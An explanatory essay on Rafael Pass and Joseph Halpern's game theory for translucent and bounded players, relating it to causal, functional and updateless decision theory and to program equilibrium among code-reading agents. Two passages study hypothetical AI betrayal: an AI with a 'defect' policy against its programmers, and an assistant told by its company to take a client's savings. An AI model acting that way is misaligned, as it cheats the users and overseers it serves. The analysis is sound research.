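# Rafael Pass's game theory for bounded agents and its bearing on how AI agents should decide

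## Rafael Pass, Joseph Halpern and the question of how AI agents should decide

Rafael Pass is a cryptographer and theoretical computer scientist. Since the late 2000s, he and Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, have worked on a game theory for players who are less idealized than those in textbooks. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each party gains depends partly on what the others do. Some of the players Pass and Halpern study may reveal a change of plan to others, and some have their payoff reduced by the effort of thinking. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, have asked a related question about how an artificial agent should decide when others can predict it, copy it or read its source code.

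### Pass's career and his work with Halpern

Pass trained as an engineer and computer scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden and took his doctorate at MIT in 2006. His adviser at MIT was the cryptographer Silvio Micali, according to Academic Tree's *Rafael Pass*. eCornell's *Rafael Pass* records that he has also worked in finance and studied logic and philosophy at the Sorbonne. He joined Cornell in 2006 and became a full professor there in 2018. In 2023 he took a second chair, in Israel, where Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Rafael Nat Josef Pass* describes his field as cryptography and its interplay with computational complexity and game theory. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Pass, 2026), a paper on blockchain economics from June 2026, lists faculty positions at Cornell Tech and the Technion, a position at Tel Aviv from which he is on leave, and consulting for Pearl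 Research Labs, during which he wrote the paper.

Pass's background in cryptography matters here because cryptographers routinely reason about adversaries with limited computing power, whereas classical game theory puts no limit on a player's. His joint work with Halpern started from this difference. The two had an unpublished manuscript on games with costly computation by 2008 and conference papers in 2010, and their *Algorithmic Rationality* summarized the framework in a few pages in June 2011. Their paper on players whose intentions may leak out dates from 2013, and *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) sets out a later version of it.

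Halpern and Pass still write together. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) generalizes a definition of causation that Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl, so that it applies in any model that specifies what would have happened otherwise. The generalized definition can handle "backtracking", which means supposing that an event had gone differently and allowing earlier facts to differ too. The decision theories below differ mainly in what they hold fixed in such a supposition.

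### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who can each stay silent or inform on the other. In the general version, each player either cooperates or defects. The table gives the payoffs in dollars, with the row player's first, and we assume that the players care only about the money.

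| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1,000,000 / 1,000,000 | 0 / 1,001,000 |
| **Row defects** | 1,001,000 / 0 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the other players do. Formally, player *i*'s strategy *s* is a best response to the others' strategies *t* if *u*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *u*(*s′*, *t*) for every alternative *s′*, where *u* is player *i*'s payoff. If she is unsure what the others will do, she compares expected payoffs, weighting the payoff in each case by the probability she gives that case.

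If Column cooperates, Row gets $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,001,000 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets nothing by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. Defecting earns Row $1,000 more either way, so it is her best response to anything Column might do, and game theorists say it *dominates* cooperating. The same is true for Column.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could gain another $1,000 by defecting, even though each would get $999,000 more if both cooperated than if both defected.

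This reasoning rests on two assumptions. Either can be dropped without the other, and Halpern and Pass drop one in each of their two lines of work. The first, built into the definition of a best response, is that the others' strategies *t* stay fixed when a player switches from *s* to *s′*. Players for whom this holds are called *opaque*. Halpern and Pass also allow for *translucent* players, who believe that if they changed strategy the others might change theirs too, for instance because word of the plan got out. The second assumption is that computation doesn't affect payoffs, so a player can take as long as she needs to work out her best strategy without lowering her payoff. In the *machine games* of Halpern and Pass, players choose Turing machines (idealized computer programs), and payoffs depend on the computation used as well as on the actions.

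### Newcomb's problem and the dilemma against a copy

Philosophers found a related difficulty in a puzzle with one decision-maker, Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives it roughly as follows. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has already left, and the contents of box B are fixed.

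The agent can calculate the expected payoffs in two ways. Let *q* be the probability that box B is full. If she treats *q* as fixed, box B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so she should take both. If she lets *q* vary with her choice, as the predictor's record suggests, box B alone is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while both boxes are worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. This second calculation favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

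As David Lewis argued in 1979, the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The agent plays the game in the table with a psychological twin, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They choose in separate rooms without communicating, and neither choice causes the other. If "the twin cooperates" replaces "box B is full", the agent's four possible payoffs are identical in the two problems, and defecting, like taking box A, adds a sure $1,000.

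### Causal, functional and updateless decision theory

Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Her choice can't affect the contents of the sealed box or what her twin does in the other room, so she holds those facts fixed, takes both boxes, and defects against her twin. The twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. This closely resembles the best-response calculation for opaque players, in which a player varies her own choice and holds everything else fixed.

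CDT's standard rival is evidential decision theory, under which the agent picks the act she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. She takes only box B and cooperates with her twin, but the theory runs into trouble in other cases. In one example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An evidential decision theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining would not protect her.

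**Functional decision theory (FDT)** is Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to get both cases right. An FDT agent regards her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, and chooses as if she were setting that output wherever anyone runs or predicts the function. Her twin runs the same function, so she compares a world in which both cooperate with a world in which both defect, and she cooperates. Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the function, so she takes one box. A lesion contains no model of her reasoning, so she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between two systems that compute the same function *subjunctive dependence*, and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working and one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other will too, even though neither affects the other.

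Defenders of CDT answer the charge that their agents end up poor by arguing that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, a view Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the philosopher James Joyce. On this view, ending up poorer than an irrational agent doesn't prove that a CDT agent made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a problem can be rigged in favor of any rule, even the rule of choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is rigged in that way, because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how she decides. This seems a fair reply to the complaint about rigging. It is less clear that it settles what someone should do once the box in front of her is already full or empty, and on that point the two camps start from different ideas of which outcomes can be attributed to a choice.

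**Updateless decision theory (UDT)** comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and an input X that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output Y. Dai models the world as a program, or a range of possible programs, in which S appears as a subroutine. For each candidate Y, the algorithm estimates how those programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never discards the possibilities that X seems to rule out. This version evaluates one output at a time. A follow-up on LessWrong in February 2010, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*, moved to choosing the whole policy, meaning the complete rule from inputs to outputs.

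Dai's example of *counterfactual mugging* shows how an agent that doesn't update can choose differently from one that does. An AI holds $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the AI $10,000 if the AI would have handed over the money on heads. If the coin lands heads, an agent that first updates on this fact compares $100 with nothing and keeps the money. A UDT agent pays, because it still weighs both branches as they looked before the toss. With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while the policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

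Dai points out a large gap in the design. The agent must know what would follow mathematically from its own code returning each possible output, and in general it cannot prove this in advance. Dai assigns the task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and leaves its workings as an open problem. FDT faces a version of the same difficulty, because an agent who imagines her decision function giving a different output is imagining that a mathematical fact is false.

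### Why alignment researchers took these theories up

Perfect predictors and exact copies of human beings are mostly philosophers' inventions, but anyone with a program's files can run a second copy of it or test it in advance to see what it will do. Two copies given the same input will return the same answer if nothing in them is random. Dai's post starts with this setting, and its question is what the program S should be, before anyone runs it.

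The argument about Newcomb's problem changes for someone designing an agent. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that even a CDT agent would gladly commit to taking one box if the commitment took effect before the prediction. People rarely get that chance, but someone who writes an AI's decision procedure before deployment makes this sort of commitment, whether she means to or not. She can therefore have practical reasons to care about the dispute even if she thinks CDT is correct for an agent already facing the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit with a similar interest in the question.

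The discussion included cooperation between AI systems from the start. A comment under Dai's post imagines two people who each design an AI, knowing that the two AIs will play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's source code. The designers would themselves defect in a one-shot game, and the commenter could not decide whether they should add an exception to an otherwise elegant algorithm so that it defects too. Since neither AI can inspect the other, any reason to cooperate must come from the similarity of their reasoning.

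### Who has connected Pass's work with AI

Pass appears to have made no public statement about AI alignment or about how AI agents should decide. Other writers have drawn the connection. His recent papers address other questions about AI. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) constructs hidden statistical marks that identify text as the product of a particular language model, but it involves no theory of choice. The blockchain paper does contain an equilibrium model, but its decision-makers are the owners of computing power, who divide it between securing a blockchain and running the AI models they sell.

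Halpern has a more direct tie. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation in AI, awarded him $123,682 for a project from 2023 to 2025 on integrating intention into cooperative AI. The grant is in his name alone and concerns intention, so it is weak evidence about his earlier work with Pass.

What we can conclude from a connection between two bodies of work depends on the kind of connection. Citations are a matter of record. For example, Halpern and Pass cite Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on program equilibrium, in which players submit programs that read one another, and they compare their own theorem with his. This shows that they knew his work and thought it relevant, although many citations are only passing mentions.

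Halpern and Pass report that in 2013 the economist Bruno Salcedo independently defined the notion they call minimax domination and used it to prove a similar characterization. Such a match is some evidence that the idea is a natural one, but not that one researcher influenced another. Halpern and Pass also name a 2003 paper by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn as perhaps the closest to their model, and Yudkowsky and Soares list a 2012 paper of his among the forerunners of FDT, but citing the same philosopher doesn't mean that either pair drew on the other.

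In other cases, two models use the same words with different meanings. Players "choose programs" both in Tennenholtz's model and in a machine game, but Tennenholtz's programs take the opponent's program as input, while the machine in a machine game takes its own player's private information. The computation that machine uses can also lower the player's payoff. A result that depends on programs taking each other's code as input therefore does not carry over to machine games, where the machines never receive that code.

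## A prisoner's dilemma in which a change of plan may be noticed

In the standard example of translucent players, from Halpern and Pass, two large firms each decide whether to sue the other. A firm that sues gains a small reward *r*, whatever the other firm does, and imposes a much larger penalty *p* on the other firm. The payoffs for *r* = 1 and *p* = 20 are below, with Firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 cooperates | Firm 2 sues |
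|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 cooperates** | 0 / 0 | −20 / 1 |
| **Firm 1 sues** | 1 / −20 | −19 / −19 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which suing takes the place of defecting. Firm 1 gets 1 more by suing, whatever Firm 2 does, so opaque firms both sue and get −19 each.

Suppose each firm must discuss its decision with its board before acting, and the decision may leak. Firm 1 plans to cooperate and expects Firm 2 to do the same. It also believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that Firm 2 would respond to a leak by suing too. If Firm 1 cooperates, it gets 0. If it sues, it gains *r* for certain and loses *p* with probability ε, so its expected payoff is *r* − ε × *p*. With ε = 0.1 this is 1 − 2 = −1, so Firm 1 does better by cooperating. The two options are equally good when ε = *r*/*p*, which here is 5%.

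The result also depends on what Firm 1 expects Firm 2 to do if nothing leaks. If Firm 2 is going to sue anyway, a leak makes no difference, and Firm 1 should sue. Let *q* be the probability that Firm 2 cooperates if Firm 1 does, and *q′* the probability that Firm 2 cooperates if Firm 1 switches to suing. Cooperating is worth −*p*(1 − *q*) to Firm 1, and suing is worth *r* − *p*(1 − *q′*). Cooperating is therefore at least as good whenever *q* − *q′* ≥ *r*/*p*, that is, whenever switching would lower the chance of Firm 2's cooperation by 5 percentage points or more. For opaque players, *q* and *q′* are equal, so the condition never holds.

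Halpern and Pass keep the original game and put the possible reactions to a leak into the players' beliefs. They decided against adding leaks to the game as extra moves, partly because a response to a leak might itself leak, and so on without limit, so a strategy would have to be an infinite object. It would also be unclear what it means for a firm to "intend" to sue if it may still revise its plan.

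### States, beliefs and the closest state

The model starts with a finite set of *states*, each of which specifies every player's strategy and beliefs. A player's beliefs are a probability distribution over the states, and she is always certain of her own strategy and beliefs.

The **closest-state function** gives the state that would result if a given player switched to a given strategy. It has to meet only two conditions. The player must be using the new strategy in the new state, and if she was using it already, the state must stay the same. The other players may do anything in the new state. If a switch would set off a chain of reactions, the function gives the state after the reactions have settled.

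To evaluate a switch, a player takes each state she considers possible, replaces it with the closest state in which she has switched, and keeps the same probabilities. She is *rational* if no switch would give her a higher expected payoff than she expects now. Let *P*(ω) be the probability she gives to state ω, *s* her present strategy, *t*(ω) the others' strategies in ω, and *f*(ω, *s′*) the closest state to ω in which she plays *s′*. The condition is that, for every alternative *s′*,

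Σ *P*(ω) × *u*(*s*, *t*(ω)) ≥ Σ *P*(ω) × *u*(*s′*, *t*(*f*(ω, *s′*))).

The usual definition of a best response has *t*(ω) on both sides, and everything else is the same.

The function returns a single state, so uncertainty about leaks has to be built into the states. Firm 1 can consider two states possible. Both firms plan to cooperate in each, but a change of plan by Firm 1 would leak in only one.

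| State | Probability | Firm 1 cooperates | Firm 1 switches to suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switch would stay secret | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| A switch would leak | 0.1 | 0 | −19 |
| **Expected payoff** | | **0** | **−1** |

### Which strategies survive

So far Firm 1 may believe anything about how Firm 2 would react, including that Firm 2 would do something foolish. Game theorists usually exclude such beliefs by assuming that the players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on. Halpern and Pass use a stronger assumption, **common counterfactual belief of rationality (CCBR)**. Under CCBR, everyone is rational and believes that the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies. Everyone also believes that, after such a switch, the others would still hold this belief about everyone else, and so on without end. A player doesn't have to believe that she herself would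 be rational after switching, since that could be true only if all her strategies were rational given her beliefs.

Their main theorem describes the strategies that players can use under CCBR. A strategy is **minimax dominated** if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. Suppose we delete every player's minimax dominated strategies, then do the same in the smaller game, and continue until no minimax dominated strategies remain. The strategies left are exactly those compatible with CCBR.

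Ordinary domination isn't enough reason to delete a strategy here, because it compares payoffs while holding the other players' behavior fixed. A translucent player can justify any strategy that isn't minimax dominated by believing that the others are now doing what suits her best and would do what suits her worst if she switched. No other beliefs favor her current strategy more, so a strategy that these beliefs can't justify can't be justified at all.

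A small game shows why the deletion has to be repeated. Two players each announce 1, 2 or 3. Both receive the smaller number, and a player who announced the larger one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 never pays more than 1, while the other announcements always pay at least 1.5, so 1 is deleted. Announcing 2 then pays at most 2 and announcing 3 pays at least 2.5, so 2 is deleted as well. Under CCBR, a player can't defend announcing 2 by claiming that the other player would punish a switch to 3 by announcing 1, because announcing 1 is never rational and CCBR rules out expecting an irrational punishment. This defense would work if the players had only the ordinary common belief in rationality, which covers what the others are doing but not what they would do after a switch.

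In the game between the firms, cooperating pays 0 at best and −20 at worst, and suing pays 1 at best and −19 at worst. Neither strategy's worst payoff is better than the other's best, so CCBR allows a firm either to cooperate or to sue.

If each firm also knows which strategy the other is using, the outcome must meet a further condition, *individual rationality*, which means that each firm gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. A firm can guarantee itself −19 by suing, so this condition excludes the outcomes in which only one firm sues and the other gets −20. Mutual cooperation and mutual suing both remain, so translucency makes cooperation possible but not certain.

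The theorem also sets no limit on how likely the firms may think a leak is, so the 5% threshold does not apply. The threshold becomes relevant again if we assume that a switch can change a firm's beliefs about its rival by at most ε, because *q* − *q′* then cannot exceed ε. Halpern and Pass suggest a restriction of this kind and leave its general study for later work.

### Translucency as an explanation of human behavior

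The model yields predictions only once the players' beliefs are specified. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) specifies them to explain why people often cooperate in one-off, anonymous experiments. Its typical player intends to cooperate. She believes that if she changed her plan, each other player would detect the change with probability α and then defect. She also believes that players who detect nothing cooperate with probability β. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*, she cooperates if and only if α × β × *b* > *c*. The firms' game has this form, with *b* = *p* = 20 and *c* = *r* = 1. If α is 0.1, a firm cooperates when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so.

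The same approach covers games with more players. In a public goods game, each of *N* people has a dollar, and each dollar contributed returns a fraction ρ of a dollar to every player. Contributing is rational if α × β × ρ × (*N* − 1) > 1 − ρ. With α = 0.1, β = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, this requires at least 14 players. The condition fits the experimental finding that people contribute more in larger groups. The model also reproduces five other regularities, including that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rises with *b* and falls with *c*. Of the rival theories that Capraro and Halpern compare with theirs, one reproduces all six. In that theory, people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off.

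Subjects in these experiments usually play over computers, where the other player can't detect a change of plan. Capraro and Halpern suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, in which others often do notice a change of heart. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can see through them, and an experiment in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice but only 63% did when they didn't. Translucency would lead us to expect this difference, because a player whose choice is already known can't react to a change of plan. But nobody had measured α, and Capraro and Halpern think that several factors probably contribute to cooperation. Their account also doesn't show that the subjects were right to cooperate, since it attributes their cooperation to beliefs that are arguably out of place in a laboratory.

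### Which counterfactual is the right one?

Decision theorists disagree about what an agent should suppose would happen if she chose differently. In this model, their disagreement is about the closest-state function.

One option is a function that changes only the player's own strategy, not the others' strategies or beliefs. CCBR then allows exactly the *rationalizable* strategies of standard game theory, which are best responses to some belief about players who are themselves giving best responses, and so on. For the firms, only suing is rationalizable. This fits CDT, whose followers hold fixed whatever their choice doesn't cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a paper on UDT, also identifies CDT as the theory that game theorists use. It cites a 1988 paper by Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang, one of two that Halpern and Pass credit for the standard result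 about rationalizability.

For the dilemma against a psychological twin, we can choose a function under which the twin switches whenever the agent does. The closest state to mutual cooperation in which the agent defects is then mutual defection, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates, as FDT recommends. The two players don't have to resemble each other perfectly, because with those payoffs *q* − *q′* needs to be only 0.001. This is the same margin that made a 50.05% accurate predictor good enough in Newcomb's problem.

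The agreement with FDT weakens once we also require CCBR. Suppose that both twins cooperate and that each would match any switch by the other. If one of them defected, both would be defecting, and the second twin would then be irrational, because she could restore mutual cooperation by switching back. So the first twin can't believe that the second would remain rational after the switch, and CCBR fails. CCBR can hold if each twin would match a switch to defection but not a switch back to cooperation. This is plausible for two firms already suing each other, but not for two runs of the same program. FDT doesn't require the copy to remain rational. When an FDT agent imagines defecting, she imagines her decision function giving the worse answer, so her copy gives that answer too.

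CDT and FDT agree about the firms, however. The decision to sue causes the leak, and the leak causes the rival to sue, so a CDT agent running Firm 1 takes this into account and cooperates when ε is above 5%. She would switch to suing only at the last moment, when a leak could no longer reach the other firm. The two theories give different answers only when the other player's choice is connected with the agent's but neither choice causally affects the other.

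In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an AI is in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they make their prediction from the code beforehand, the AI's choice has no effect on the prediction, and a CDT agent defects. With the payoffs in their paper (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects), cooperating is better if *q* − *q′* is at least 0.5. Programmers who match the AI's choice 90% of the time give a difference of 0.8, so an agent that takes into account the connection between its choice and theirs cooperates. If the programmers instead watch the AI's reasoning as it happens and respond when its plan changes, the change has a causal effect on them, and a CDT agent has the same reason to cooperate as Firm 1.

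Halpern and Pass treat the function as part of the description of the situation. They don't say which function is correct when there is no causal path, and their theorem holds whichever one the players believe in. Soares and Fallenstein report that the problem Dai left open, working out what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output, still had no satisfactory solution. The translucency model doesn't solve it, because we have to decide how the copy would respond before we can use the model to work out what is rational.

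An FDT supporter may object that CDT's function leads to an impossible state, in which the same program gives two different outputs for the same input. But Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's hypotheticals contain impossibilities too. That leaves the dispute about whether ending up richer is evidence of rationality, which the theorem about CCBR does not help settle.

### Dependency equilibria

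In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003), which Halpern and Pass consider perhaps the closest work to their own, Spohn tries to show that cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational. Spohn's shorter *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) defines the kind of equilibrium involved. The definition starts with a joint probability distribution over the players' actions, which may be correlated in any way. This distribution gives the probability of each action by Bob, given each action by Ann. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if every action that Ann takes with positive probability maximizes her expected payoff, calculated with these conditional probabilities, and the same is true for Bob.

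Conditional probabilities are undefined given an action with probability zero, so Spohn treats such cases as limits of distributions in which every combination of actions has positive probability. Suppose that Ann and Bob almost always both cooperate, and that in nearly all of the remaining cases they both defect. Then Bob almost certainly cooperates given that Ann does, and probably defects given that she defects. Cooperating is therefore better for her, and mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in the limit as the exceptions become rarer. Mutual defection also remains a dependency equilibrium, as it does for the two firms, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

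The obvious objection is that each player's action would have to influence the other's, which is a causal loop. Spohn had the idea some 24 years before this paper but at first put it aside because he doubted it made sense. He answers that the actions can be correlated through a common cause that shapes both players' decision situations. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, a later paper, raises the difficulty that game theorists normally treat a player's choice as an intervention from outside the model, which would cut the choice off from any common cause. This resembles the disagreement between CDT's defenders and critics about the twin.

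Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, makes stronger assumptions than CCBR and obtains at most one solution. The players are rational and know each other's strategies in every possible world, including those in which someone has chosen differently. The procedure deletes all outcomes that aren't individually rational, recalculates what each player can guarantee herself among the remaining outcomes, and repeats. For the firms, the first round leaves mutual cooperation and mutual suing. A firm that cooperates is now sure of 0, so the second round removes mutual suing and leaves only mutual cooperation. This definite answer depends on perfect prediction, and two firms with a 10% chance of a leak are far from meeting that assumption.

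### Citations between the two literatures

The main papers on FDT and UDT don't cite the work on translucent players. Its first version appeared in 2013, after Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) but before the papers by Yudkowsky and Soares and by Soares and Fallenstein. Halpern and Pass don't cite any of these authors either.

Soares and Fallenstein cite Spohn's 2012 article, which argues that causal decision theorists should take only one box, but they don't cite him for dependency equilibria. They credit him with independently discovering one of the two main ideas behind UDT, that an agent should consider changes in the output of her decision algorithm and not just in her physical act. Fourny is a more direct link, since he discusses Newcomb's problem, CDT and CCBR in one paper, but his subject is game theory and not the alignment of AI systems.

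## Programs that read or simulate one another

A translucent player only suspects that others would react to a change of plan. If players instead submit programs that receive each other's source code before acting, they can write the reaction into the programs. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* in 2004 for a Nash equilibrium between such programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses the term *open-source game theory* for the wider study of agents that can read each other's code.

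### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest such program, CliqueBot, compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma with the million-dollar payoffs, each gets $1,000,000. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects against her and she gets at most $1,000. Neither player gains by changing her program alone, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the programs play only once.

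Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any individually rational outcome in this way. Each program plays its part in the outcome if the other's text matches, and otherwise punishes the other player as severely as it can. If programs may randomize, this punishment limits a deviating player to what she could have guaranteed herself anyway. An individually rational outcome gives her at least that much, so she can't gain by deviating. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*. They describe which outcomes are possible but don't predict which one will occur, since other pairs of programs, such as two that always defect, are also in equilibrium.

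A designer who considers submitting a different program still holds the other designer's program fixed. Only the output of that program changes, because its input has changed. For this reason Fourny (2019), in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, calls the counterfactuals in program equilibrium "essentially Nashian". He places translucency between Nash's assumption of independent decisions and perfect prediction. The designers are choosing programs, and the usual definition of a best response applies to that choice, although someone who saw only the actions might well describe the players as translucent, since Column would have defected if Row had. A follower of CDT can therefore submit CliqueBot and still follow her theory, because the program she submits causally affects what the other program does.

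### Proofs and simulations

If two people write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, their programs will defect against each other, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Later designs respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

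Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it first proves that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, about 95% guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the program would defect. The copies cooperate because of a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, for proofs of limited length. By this theorem, if the proof system can prove that a short enough proof of a statement would make the statement true, it can also prove the statement itself. "Both copies cooperate" is such a statement, because finding a proof of it causes them to cooperate. The proof avoids an infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate".

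CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It looks more generous than DupocBot, but the same theorem implies that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when CupodBot plays DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a specific proof system. Swapping the names of the two actions turns any proof in that system into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates.

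Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, so Cooper and colleagues study programs that simulate their opponent instead of proving things about it. They start with a program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has the same chance of cooperating outright, so the chain eventually stops.

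Suppose one of the two firms deciding whether to sue runs such a program, with a 10% chance of cooperating outright. A rival that always sues gains 1 but has a 90% chance of being sued in return, in which case it loses 20. Its average payoff is therefore −17, so it would do better to cooperate. Cooperation remains an equilibrium as long as the program simulates with a probability of at least *r*/*p*, which is 5% here, the same threshold as for the probability of a leak.

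With three or more players, each program may have to simulate several others, and the simulations can multiply faster than they stop. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program draw a random number of rounds and simulate the others only at earlier rounds. If the programs share a source of randomness, they can sustain any outcome that gives every player strictly more than the payoff the others could hold her to. Without shared randomness, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. In one example, three pirates can't sustain an equal split of 30 gold pieces, because the only effective punishment requires two pirates to act together, and their independent random draws prevent them from doing so reliably.

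### Threats that hurt the punisher

Halpern and Pass compare their theorem with Tennenholtz's. For the two firms, program equilibrium and CCBR with known strategies allow the same outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual suing, because a rational firm might sue anyway. The two approaches allow different outcomes in the game of announcing 1, 2 or 3, whose payoffs are below.

| | Column announces 1 | Column announces 2 | Column announces 3 |
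|---|---|---|---|
| **Row announces 1** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1.5 | 1 / 1.5 |
| **Row announces 2** | 1.5 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2.5 |
| **Row announces 3** | 1.5 / 1 | 2.5 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

Suppose each player submits a program that announces 2 if the other program is identical and 1 if it isn't. Both get 2. If one player submits a different program, the other's program announces 1 and the deviator gets at most 1.5. So (2, 2) is a program equilibrium, although both players would be better off at (3, 3). The most a player can guarantee herself in this game is 1.5, so (2, 3), (3, 2) and (3, 3) are individually rational too, and programs can sustain all four outcomes.

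CCBR allows only (3, 3), because it rules out the threat to announce 1, which is never rational to carry out.

If players have only the ordinary common belief in rationality, they can believe that threat again. Halpern and Pass prove that if the players also know each other's strategies, all individually rational outcomes are possible again, including the other three in this game.

Which of these results is relevant depends on whether the punisher is bound to carry out the threat. A submitted program will carry it out even if this costs its designer money, because she can no longer intervene, but a firm that learns of a leak still has to decide whether to sue. Halpern and Pass add that Tennenholtz's model assumes everyone knows the programs, which they don't need to assume, and that it is unclear how to define common belief in rationality in his model.

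Critch and colleagues credit Halpern and Pass, and also Capraro and Halpern, with showing that partial transparency is closer to how human institutions interact and gives more opportunity for outcomes that are good for everyone. They caution that common knowledge of rationality, including rationality after a switch, may be unrealistic for present-day systems and institutions. Still, they suggest that the results could motivate people to design agents that are more translucent and would remain rational after a switch. Their doubt about common knowledge is a good objection to the theorem about CCBR, but it doesn't affect Firm 1's decision to cooperate, which depends only on Firm 1's beliefs about leaks and its rival's response. The number game gives some support to the design suggestion, because agents that satisfied CCBR could not get stuck at (2, 2).

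### Paying to simulate

The clearest link from cooperative AI to translucency is *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), which studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. If Bobble has told it to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. Bobble then shares some of the source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and see what it will do. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

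| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25 / 25 | −100 / 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| **Alice simulates, then decides** | 18 / 25 | −7 / 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium, and Alice walks out. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Neither has a reason to change. In thousands of dollars, Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 1/6 × 150 = 25 by defecting, while Alice gets 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25 by trusting and 0.93 × 18 − 0.07 × 7 = 16.25 by simulating. Compared with when Alice walks out, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

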